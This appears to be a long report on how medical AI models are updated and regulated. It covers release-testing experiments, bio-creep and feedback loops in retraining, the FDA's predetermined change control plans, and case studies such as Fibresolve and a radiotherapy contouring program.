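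For sepsis, AEGIS rejects a new version if its sensitivity on the fixed test set is below 65%. A version that meets this minimum goes to clinicians if its sensitivity is under 66%, its specificity is under 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version. AEGIS approves a version that passes these checks, but adds extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of inputs have shifted or the software finds a problem with fairness or explainability.

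AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the version already in use if its sensitivity on the newest patients falls below 65% or 2 to 3 points below its earlier test result, or if more than 90% of inputs have shifted. It can therefore approve a replacement while warning that the current version is unsafe. The most serious result is a rejection together with an alarm, because the hospital then has a failing program and no acceptable replacement.

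The comparison with the first approved version guards against bio-creep. It led AEGIS to send a version to clinicians because its sensitivity was 70.2%, against 72.3% for the original, even though that version was well above the safety floor. But the evidence for holding it back was weak. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training data, the test set had about 360 cases, and the gap was seven or eight patients. When Afdideh and colleagues redrew the test sample 1,000 times, only 59% of the samples gave the same verdict.

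The next version was slightly worse, at 69.7%, yet AEGIS approved it. Under the rule as written, that version should also have gone to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the comparison with the original was deferred because the alarm was sounding for the version in use. That alarm came from a batch of 100 records that the researchers had deliberately distorted. Replacing a failing program quickly can make sense, but this exception means one faulty data feed could lower the standard for the next release.

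Afdideh and colleagues also tested AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by how much its outlines overlapped with an expert's. To be approved, a new version had to beat the last approved one on 200 patients scanned after treatment. The seventh version scored 0.742. Training then continued on scans taken before surgery, and AEGIS rejected the next five versions, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. Scores on the incoming pre-surgery scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931 before the last round, although each batch held different patients. A hospital that mostly scans people before surgery might have preferred one of the rejected versions.

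The brain tumour results also contain an unintended example of bio-creep. Afdideh and colleagues found that allowing each version to score up to 0.019 below the last approved one would have reversed all five rejections. Each approval would have lowered the standard for the next version, and the score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698, still above the safety floor of 0.676.

AEGIS has other weaknesses. It reuses the same test patients for every version. In these experiments, it also compared single scores with thresholds, though Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples. In the sepsis experiment, every batch entered the training data whatever the verdict, so records from another hospital weakened a later version. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it did not predict anything in advance. AEGIS relies on experts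 to label new cases correctly.

### Models retrained on data they have altered

A model that changes how people are treated also changes the records used to train its next version. In the sepsis example described earlier, early antibiotics cut the recorded cases from 40 to 25 in every 100 patients who set off the alarm. A model retrained on those records predicts a 25% risk for these patients. If the ward's alarm sounds only above 30%, it no longer sounds for them, so they get antibiotics later and 40 in every 100 develop sepsis. The next version is trained on those cases and predicts a 40% risk, so the alarm sounds again. If this cycle continued, every second version would miss these patients, even though each version fitted its training data well.

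*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* describes this problem in general terms and applies it to credit as well as medicine. If a bank lowers the credit limits of borrowers with poor scores, fewer of them may default. A model trained on the results may then rate these borrowers as safe, leading the bank to raise their limits again.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the prediction will appear correct. A lender could produce the same effect by charging risky borrowers so much interest that they can't repay. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies when this happens and finds that a model's ranking of patients may get worse because using it helps them. A release test that forbids any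 decline in AUROC could then favour the more harmful version.

Errors can also accumulate. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinicians who act on imperfect predictions change the outcomes in future data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) warns that updates can amplify a model's mistakes unless developers work to prevent it. For example, a radiologist might accept a program's wrong reading, which would then enter the next training set as a correct answer.

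Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated these loops in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (Belli, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, 2023). They retrained a model after it had been in use, built a new model after another had been in use, and ran two models at the same time. The models trained on the altered data did worse than the original in every scenario, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The size of the loss depends on how often doctors follow a prediction and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to assume both.

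Scotland's health service faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when researchers built the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them. The researchers also couldn't take their trained model out of the secure system that held patients' records. Staff had to retrain it elsewhere, with different software versions and a different split of the data, then check that its accuracy and calibration matched. The version that went into use therefore differed slightly from the one the researchers had first tested.

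*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests removing outcomes that the earlier model may have influenced. This could reduce the bias, but it could also remove many of the highest-risk patients, since they set off the alarms. Vaid and colleagues recommended that hospitals record whose care a prediction affected, and that developers simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it. A hospital could also hide the scores for a random group of patients, though this is hard to justify if the scores help. Feedback also complicates the choice of test data, because records from before the model's release become outdated and newer ones already reflect its use.

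### Variation over time and between hospitals

An update that improves average accuracy can still make care less consistent. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish changes in a product over time from differences between copies of it at the same moment. They think the latter have received too little attention. Copies that each learn from their own hospital's patients will become increasingly different, so regulators might have to monitor every copy, and a disastrous failure in one could discredit them all.

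Doctors also have to know how far to trust a program, which is difficult if it keeps changing. Hatherley and Sparrow add that a model can suddenly lose old abilities as it learns new ones, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. They concede that doctors already cope with changing tools and with equipment that differs between hospitals, but worry that adaptive models may change too quickly for doctors to keep up. The concern is strongest for continuous learning, because a hospital that installs two new versions a year can explain each one to its staff.

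Hatherley and Sparrow see little new difficulty for consent where software only supports a decision, because doctors do not usually tell patients which technologies informed their advice. They see more difficulty with software that helps to deliver treatment, such as a surgical robot. A patient who returns after a year, or moves to another hospital, may face different risks from the same product, and the maker may be unable to say what they are. A hospital could partly meet this objection by telling patients the latest measured complication rate and how much it has varied, since patients already accept that results differ from one surgeon to another.

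Whether local learning is fair is harder to settle. It could help minorities who were scarce in the original training data, but it could also leave one hospital with a copy that stops improving. Federated learning would avoid differences between hospitals' copies by training one shared model across hospitals without moving patients' records. But it requires computing equipment and standard data formats that some hospitals can't afford, and a shared model may work well for the largest group of patients but worse for others. Hatherley and Sparrow therefore regard the choice between local and shared models as partly political.

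Whether unequal performance is unfair depends on the alternative. Suppose a shared model detects 80% of cases at two hospitals, while local versions would detect 90% at one and 82% at the other. Local learning widens the gap, but patients at both hospitals benefit, and insisting on equality would harm some without helping anyone. If the second hospital's local version detected only 75%, its patients would have good reason to complain. Regulators need results from each hospital to tell these cases apart, and they need such results for locked models too.

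### The argument against locking by default

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen challenged the idea that a locked model is the safe choice. In a preprint of the paper, they argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the central risks, which they identified as drift in the inputs, drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and instability, where a model may treat similar patients differently. A locked model is exposed to all three. They wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020), the same four went further and called for regulating the wider system around the software.

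The fixed model in Perth declined, which supports their view of locking but does not show that monitoring can replace advance plans. Monitoring detects a bad update only after people have been exposed to it, and a lender may wait a year for the outcomes that reveal it. A test agreed in advance can stop the update before release. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, approving every version left the program no better than guessing when the proposed versions kept getting worse. Monitoring might have caught that decline, but somebody would still have needed a rule for choosing the next version.

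Another approach is to monitor a locked model and retrain it only after finding out why its performance has fallen. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software for examining tissue samples, recommends that laboratories do this. If a new scanner setting has changed the colours of the images, for instance, correcting the setting may be safer than retraining the model on the altered images. The review treats decline as a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study that found worsening performance in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but warns against applying that figure to pathology.

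Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen are right that a locked model can become unsafe. Their proposal would reduce the role of advance plans but not eliminate it. But when a model needs to change, the maker still has to show that the replacement is better, and bio-creep, repeated testing and feedback make that harder than it looks.

### How often to update

More frequent updates don't always help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model of emergency admissions on six years of later data. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Retraining every three months would have required checking twice as many updates as retraining every six months, with no gain in ranking.

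A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose accuracy falls by d points a month and each update fully restores it. Each update also adds a loss of K point-months from review and risk, where one point-month is the harm from being one point less accurate for a month. If the maker updates every T months, the average loss is dT/2 from ageing plus K/T from updating. This total is smallest when T equals the square root of 2K/d, where it equals the square root of 2Kd.

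If accuracy falls by 0.2 points a month and each update carries a burden equivalent to 2.5 point-months of lost accuracy, the best interval is 5 months and the average loss is 1 point. If heavier review raises that burden to 10 point-months, the best interval becomes 10 months and the average loss doubles to 2 points. A moderate error in the interval adds less loss. A maker that updates every 10 months when 5 would be best loses 1.25 points on average instead of 1.

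Real models don't lose accuracy at a steady rate, and an update may not restore all of it. A point of accuracy also matters more in some uses than in others. More importantly, this calculation counts the burden of review but not the bad updates that review prevents. Suppose one in ten updates that pass the lighter review is bad and makes the program 20 points less accurate for five months. Each bad update then does 100 point-months of harm, which averages to 10 per update and raises the total burden of an update under lighter review to 12.5 point-months. The average accuracy loss is then about 2.2 points, and the heavier review is the better choice if it catches those failures.

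## How predetermined change control plans work in the United States

Before changing a device it already sells, a company must work out whether it needs the FDA's permission. The answer depends on how the device reached the market, as the FDA explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A device with a 510(k) needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. A device with premarket approval needs a supplement for any change that affects its safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

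Both tests apply to improvements as well as to changes that might do harm. A retrained model that finds many more cancers is a significantly more effective device, so its maker would normally need a new 510(k) before releasing it.

The maker applies the test itself, using FDA guidance on device changes. If it decides that a change falls below the threshold, it records the change and goes ahead. The maker of a device with premarket approval also reports such changes to the FDA periodically. A maker that misjudges the threshold may sell an unauthorized version.

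Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a planned change, and the tests that the new version will have to pass, along with the device itself. The manufacturer can later make the change without another submission. Plans are only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

### The law and the guidance

The FDA proposed change plans in 2019, and Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on December 29, 2022, giving them a firm legal basis. Under that section, a maker needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The changed device must keep its intended use. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the existing device the maker compared it with. The FDA can require a plan to include labelling for the device as it changes, performance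 requirements, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for device makers, FDA staff said the section covers every type of device and that plans are optional. The agency also authorises plans for De Novo devices under another part of the Act.

Section 515C also determines which version of a device a competitor can use as its predicate. Suppose a program reached the market with a sensitivity of 85%, and its maker raised that to 92% under a plan. A rival seeking a 510(k) has to compare its product with the 85% version. The rival therefore cannot rely on a version that the FDA has not reviewed, but it also only has to match the weaker one. If the FDA later clears the improved version in a new submission, that version can serve as a predicate too.

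The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023, a final version in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. In the webinar, FDA staff called the policy in the December version substantially similar to the draft. The December version broadened the scope from devices that use machine learning to AI devices generally. It also specified which kinds of submission can establish or amend a plan, and added to the types of change a plan may include. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, noted a new section on version control. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, a law firm's comparison, found that some of the changes matched an August 2024 draft on plans for devices without AI. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*,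 judged that the acceptable types of change and the required parts of a plan had changed little.

The August 2025 revision seems to have been even smaller. According to *RA/QA News Roll*, an industry newsletter (The FDA Group, 2025), the FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. In the December text, the agency had taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order and said the guidance promoted the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the August version (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), describes the same three-part plan and cites six examples at the same page numbers as in the December version.

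The guidance is advice, and makers can propose other ways to satisfy the law. But an authorised plan becomes part of the device, and the maker has to follow it.

### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the plan should give the reason for each change and the performance the changed device should reach. For example, reviewers could assess a plan to retrain the program on images from the same types of scanner and raise sensitivity from 85% to at least 88% without lowering specificity. A promise to "improve the model with new data" would be too vague.

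The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan. A maker may improve measured performance by retraining on the same kind of input. It may add new sources of that input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or make limited additions to the inputs, such as the patient's age. It may also adapt the device to a subgroup of the original patient population, once it has enough data on that subgroup. A plan should normally not change the device's indications, meaning the disease and the patients for which the FDA authorised it. One possible exception is naming another device that works with the product.

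The modification protocol, the second part, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

Data management covers how the maker will collect new cases, decide which patients to include and establish the right answer for each case (the reference standard). Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients and care. It also asks makers that plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it, the repeated testing problem described earlier.

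In the retraining component, the maker identifies which parts of the model may change, from a few coefficients to the whole architecture, and must justify any change to the architecture. The maker also states what will trigger retraining, such as a set date, a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift.

In performance evaluation, the maker commits to measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it has a new version to test. The FDA's example is an intensive care alarm whose maker wants fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 points, so the test must show that a new version's true rate is above 87%. A version that detects 89% of 400 emergencies does not pass, because its true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. It would pass if it detected 89% of 2,000 emergencies,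 because the lowest plausible rate would then be above 87%.

The FDA expects makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, small losses accumulated when each version had to match only its predecessor. Makers also have to check that the update has not damaged features that were supposed to stay the same.

Update procedures, the last component, cover how the new version reaches hospitals, what the maker tells users, how it tests cybersecurity, how it monitors the device afterwards, and whether it can restore the previous version. Methods can differ between changes, so the FDA suggests a table linking each change to its methods.

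In the impact assessment, the third part of the plan, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including possible bias, against the device with no changes. The manufacturer also assesses the combined effect of the changes. For example, retraining an alarm to ignore borderline signals might be safe on its own, and so might letting it use a cheaper sensor, but together these changes might make the alarm miss real emergencies that the cheaper sensor records only faintly.

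The FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with the device as it would be after each listed change. If it is not, the maker can withdraw the plan and still obtain authorisation for the device. The FDA also considers the maker's quality system, which is the set of formal procedures the maker uses to design, produce and check devices. It must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's production controls don't meet FDA rules. It can refuse a plan in a 510(k) if failure to meet those rules is likely to create a serious risk to health.

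### Changes that fit and changes that do not

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices analyses photographs of skin lesions to help doctors make a diagnosis. The maker validated the device with one camera, but under its change control plan it can add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker tests two more phones by the agreed method and finds performance statistically equivalent to the original. It can release the update without a new submission because the plan specified both the change and the test.

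The same maker would need a new submission to use a thermographic camera, which records heat. The plan covered ordinary cameras, so the FDA had not considered how the model would perform on heat images. A version for patients to use themselves would also need a new submission, even with the same model and photographs. A patient might take a reassuring result as a reason not to seek care, even when a doctor would notice that it looks wrong, and the plan contained no safeguards against such risks.

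A change covered by the plan can still need a new submission. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition at individual hospitals. The maker retrains it but has to use a different reference standard (the definition of the right answer) from the one it had named, so the FDA would require a new submission. The agency had agreed to a pass mark based on the original standard, and the same score against a different standard could mean something else.

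The FDA also reads plans literally. A third hypothetical device highlights possible abnormalities in shoulder ultrasound images of adults and children, and its plan allows retraining to improve detection. After retraining the device, the maker wants to advertise better results in a subset of children. The maker needs a new submission because the plan did not mention an improvement specific to those children, even though they were already among the device's intended patients.

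### Labels, records and failed tests

The FDA recommends that makers state in a device's labelling that it has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should describe the change, the data behind it, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. The labelling should leave out planned changes not yet made, because users might think the device already had them. Many devices carry a unique device identifier, a code for tracing them, and each new version or model needs a new one. The public summary of the device should outline the planned changes, the tests and the performance that a new version must reach, but makers can withhold trade secrets.

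The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell them if the result is meaningfully different. Both questions matter to hospitals, but the FDA does not require a particular answer to either.

Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter that authorises the device. For each update, the maker has to produce and keep on file the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. An inspector could reconstruct from these records how a version came to be released, but a hospital would usually have to rely on the labelling and the device's public summary. When the maker next applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has made in the meantime. The FDA uses this summary to understand the current device, but doesn't intend to review the adequacy of those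 updates again.

If a new version fails its test, the maker must record the failure and may not release that change. The maker can test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong data file. This exception is reasonable, but it gives a maker that dislikes a result some room to look for an excuse to retest.

For a change that isn't in the plan, the maker decides under the ordinary rule whether a submission is needed. A maker that carries out a planned change differently from how the plan describes it will need a submission in most cases. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which gives the FDA legal grounds to have it seized or to seek an injunction. A maker may leave a planned change undone, or send the FDA an ordinary submission instead.

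Amending the plan usually also requires a submission, although the FDA intends to focus on whatever has changed most. Each plan applies to one authorised version of the device. FDA staff explained in the webinar that if a maker significantly changes the device outside its plan, it has to establish the plan again for the new version.

### Automatic updates and local versions

The description of modifications must state whether people or software will release each update. The FDA calls an update manual if any step involves human action, review or decision, and automatic, or "continuous learning", if software puts it into effect. Devices also differ in how often they update. The FDA calls a device that its maker updates once a year "primarily 'locked'", while another might adapt continuously as it receives new data.

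The FDA "will consider" plans that let a device update itself without a person releasing each change. It weighs the device's benefits and risks, the particular change and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change and discuss the idea with the agency before applying. For instance, a manufacturer might let an alarm adjust its threshold for each ward between two limits, after showing that the device is safe throughout that range.

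The FDA gives no example of a plan for continuous learning. In all six of its hypothetical cases, the maker itself retrains or tests the new version. The other requirements also make continuous learning difficult. The maker needs test data that developers have not seen, a correct answer for every case, a result that meets the pass mark, and labelling that gives current performance. Software could do much of this where it receives the correct answers automatically. For example, a program that predicts blood sugar could compare each prediction with the next reading. This would be much harder for a program whose correct answers come from a biopsy or a panel of specialists. Continuous learning is therefore possible under US rules, but Afdideh and colleagues found that the devices makers sell are generally locked between releases.

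Makers must also say whether an update will go to every device (a global change) or differ between hospitals or patients (a local one). For local changes, the plan must explain which conditions justify a different version, and the labelling should reflect the version each site uses. The FDA's main example of a local change is the ventilator software, whose maker installs the retrained model only at the hospitals concerned. The FDA accepts that local and automatic updates may need different monitoring, but it does not prescribe a method. Hatherley and Sparrow worry that regulators might have to monitor every copy, but under this approach that problem falls first to the maker.

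### Fibresolve, an update under an authorised plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when scans are inconclusive they may turn to a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA authorised the program in 2024 through a De Novo request that included a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues compared that version with its successor in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026). Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

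The first version used only the scan. The second version adds another model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out), and it combines the results of the two models. If any of these three values is missing, the program uses the first version. The maker made no other changes, and it trained the new model on the same group of patients as the original.

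The plan required the second version to meet the same statistical endpoints for overall sensitivity and specificity that the first version had met. The researchers tested whether sensitivity was above 30% and specificity above 80%. The plan also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points against the first version. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients at two US centres, drawn from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of these patients. The FDA had authorised the first version partly on its results in the same group.

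| Patients | What the program did correctly | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Identified the disease | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All 300 | Ruled it out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Identified the disease | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Ruled it out | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

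The second version passed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7. The version would also have passed on both measures with a margin of 2 points instead of 10.

These results don't establish that the second version is better. The two versions gave different answers for only 10 of the 300 patients. The totals imply that the update corrected eight wrong answers and made two correct answers wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference and described the improvement as modest. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, each version detected only 11.8% of cases.

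A 10-point margin seems generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, because a 10-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The maker based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version's performance, which was 31.0% for sensitivity. A margin chosen this way depends on the size of the original study as well as on how much harm is tolerable. With four times as many patients, the interval would have been about half as wide and the margin about 5 points.

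In this case, however, the overall endpoints were much stricter than the margin. To show at the usual 5% significance level that sensitivity exceeds 30%, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 cases, and the first version found 34. For specificity, it has to clear at least 184 of the 217 other patients, and the first version cleared 188. A new version could therefore do only slightly worse than the original on these patients and still pass. As long as the maker keeps these endpoints and patients, they also limit how far test performance can fall over a series of updates.

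A more serious weakness is that the new version was tested on the same patients as the first. Reusing them made the comparison precise, because any difference between the versions came from the software, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a new external validation. No case was used for both training and testing. However, the developers already knew how the first version had performed on these patients, and the risk of tailoring the program to them will grow if later versions are tested on them too. The test also cannot detect drift, since its most recent cases date from 2018.

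Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that such an improvement could take years to reach clinics under earlier rules, and that plans shorten the wait substantially. They do not state how long the Fibresolve update took, so their account doesn't show how much time its plan saved.

### Monitoring after release

A plan should also explain how the maker will monitor the device as it changes. The FDA asks how the maker will link adverse events to particular versions, detect worse performance in subgroups of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version. It also asks how the maker will track wrong diagnoses that do not count as adverse events. This could help reveal the gradual decline that Babic and colleagues found missing from the FDA's reporting system, but only for devices with plans. Even with a plan, a maker can argue that its device needs no monitoring beyond the usual controls.

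In January 2025, the FDA published a broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle and on what to include in a premarket submission. It encourages makers to describe how they will watch for declining performance in use, whether or not they have a change plan. *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (Nichols, 2025) still listed it as a draft that July.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

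The main objection to change plans is that they cover only what the maker foresaw when it applied. Machine learning is useful partly because new data can reveal something unexpected. In the FDA's example of the intensive care alarm, described earlier, the maker would need a new submission to add the ability to predict emergencies. The limit can restrict even minor experiments. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did not measure how much age, sex and lung capacity each contributed to Fibresolve's results, because that would have meant building versions outside the plan's scope.

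The FDA limits what a plan can cover partly for legal reasons. The agency has to conclude that the device will be safe and effective after each change, or substantially equivalent to its predicate, and it can't do so for a change that nobody has described. Section 515C also requires that changes made under a plan stay within the device's intended use. The FDA says most changes to a device's indications would be difficult to assess in advance. A short list of specific changes is also quicker to review.

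A maker can plan for drift without predicting why its model will lose accuracy, because the plan only has to say what the maker will do in response. A plan to retrain on recent patients whenever sensitivity falls below 85% would work after a new scanner, a change in treatment or an epidemic, as long as retraining on the same inputs solved the problem. The plan doesn't cover a remedy it didn't describe. If an epidemic makes a blood test essential for telling two diseases apart, and the plan never mentioned that test, the maker has to go back to the FDA before adding it, possibly when doctors most need the update.

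Makers can reduce this risk by planning for more changes, and the FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader plan. But each additional change requires its own methods, pass marks and risk assessment, and some of that work will be wasted if the maker never needs the change.

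## How device makers have used change plans

Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan, according to Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Makers with differing levels of experience were generally able to obtain plans, so inexperience does not seem to prevent companies from getting one. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and write that the barriers to use remain unidentified.

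### Three counts of plans

Two other studies report different figures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers only devices from 2024 and found 28 plans, 15 of them in radiology, from makers in nine countries. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers every radiology product on the FDA's list of AI devices up to April 2026.

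| What the researchers counted | Total | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| AI devices authorised in 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Radiology AI submissions up to April 2026 | 1,080 | 34 | 3.1% |

The radiology share is low partly because the total includes products from before plans existed. Of the 34 plans, 22 came in 2025. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices that year. At most about 9% of those devices had a plan.

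The figure for 2024 is harder to reconcile with the others. Twenty-eight plans in 2024 and 22 radiology plans in 2025 make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The studies may have used different evidence. The FDA's database has a yes-or-no entry for an authorised plan, and the entry for MR Contour DL, a GE HealthCare program, is "No" (FDA, 2025). The 2024 count instead came from the FDA's summary of each device. In the radiology review, the database and the summaries disagreed for 9 of the 34 devices.

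The 2024 study probably also missed some devices. It describes 168 authorisations as a record for a single year. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, counts 335 in 2025. Subtracting those from the 794 devices in Dabek's sample leaves 459 for 2023 and 2024, or about 230 a year. The true share for 2024 may therefore be lower than 16.7%. On any of these counts, most makers sell AI devices without a plan.

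### What outsiders can learn about a plan

Dabek and colleagues also checked how much of each plan the public can see. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were public for 72% of plans, so makers that published an impact assessment generally published the other three parts too.

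Among plans that explained how users would learn of an update, 70% used the labelling or instructions for use, 33% used messages in the software, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Just over half (55%) used at least two of these methods. Using more than one matters because a radiologist who has used a program for years may never reopen its instructions.

The radiology review scored each plan's public documentation out of 8, using a checklist based on the FDA's December 2024 guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. Most of the planned changes involved retraining the algorithm on new data, making it work with more equipment or optimising it. The public summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

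Despite these gaps, a plan with a score of 0 could still contain every test the FDA wanted. FDA reviewers see a confidential file, while the public gets a summary that the maker writes. Carvalho and colleagues describe the contents of that summary as an FDA recommendation. A hospital can't check whether the plan itself is complete, and if the summary doesn't mention monitoring, the hospital can't tell whether the maker is watching for drift or only waiting for complaints.

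### A plan for radiotherapy software

Contour ProtégéAI+, from MIM Software, has one of the more informative public summaries. The program outlines organs on CT and MR scans to help staff plan radiotherapy. It does not outline tumours, and a trained professional has to review its work. The FDA (2026) cleared a new version in March 2026, along with a plan that allows five types of change. MIM may add models for CT or MR scans, and for cone-beam CT images from certain Elekta radiotherapy machines. It may retrain a model on better data, or retrain it using an architecture that the FDA has already cleared. It may also retest its existing CT models and release them for the Elekta images.

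Every organ in a new model has to pass at least two of three tests. The first scores the overlap between the program's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1. An organ the program has never outlined before needs a score of about 0.5 if it is small, 0.65 if medium and 0.8 if large. The second measures the average distance between the two outlines, which must be below 3 millimetres. In the third, users rate the outlines from 1 to 5, and the average must be at least 3, the point at which correcting an outline takes less time than drawing it from scratch. MIM also estimates how much editing the whole model's outlines would need and checks results by age, sex and scanner, among other things.

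The two-out-of-three rule lets a structure qualify even if it fails one test. In the version that the FDA cleared, users rated the outlines of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, only 2.6 on average, but the chiasm qualified because it passed the other two tests.

To pass on overlap or distance, a retrained model must also be non-inferior to the latest released version. This is stricter than the test for the original clearance, in which MIM compared its new models with an older method that fits outlines from a library of past patients. Comparing only with the latest version could allow bio-creep, where small losses add up over successive updates, but the 3-millimetre limit and an overlap threshold based on previously published results should restrain it. The public summary gives no non-inferiority margin for future updates, so outsiders can't calculate how much performance could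 fall in a single update. The summary also mentions a list of specific models and organs that MIM intends to add, but the list is only in the plan.

The FDA cleared the previous version, which had no plan, in February 2025. The next version, cleared almost 14 months later, added a model for brain MR scans and replaced the one for the male pelvis. The brain model uses the old architecture, so MIM could now add a similar model without a submission if its plan lists it. The pelvis model uses a new architecture, and none of the five types of change covers another new architecture.

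GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance in June. According to the FDA's documents, MIM retrains and tests each model, then tells customers by email or in person that an update is available. Customers receive release notes describing the changes and any cautions, and decide whether to install the update. The program is a locked algorithm between releases, and two hospitals may run different versions if one has declined an update. Two months after the announcement, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) contradicted the FDA's documents by describing the plan as allowing the company to deploy updates automatically.

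Other plans are narrower. The one for Fibresolve, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested, allowed its maker to add a few patient measurements to a program that had read only scans. The FDA (2026) has also made a change plan part of the definition of one type of device, machine-learning programs that take measurements from radiology images. Its final order placed these programs in class II, its middle category of risk, with special controls that apply to every device of that type.

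### Why so few makers have plans

Timing accounts for some of the low use. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. The median 510(k) review of an AI device in 2024 took 151 days, so a typical device cleared before May 2025 was submitted before the guidance was final. The rise in radiology plans during 2025 fits this explanation. But more than 90% of radiology AI devices cleared that year had no plan, so many makers either did not want one or could not get one.

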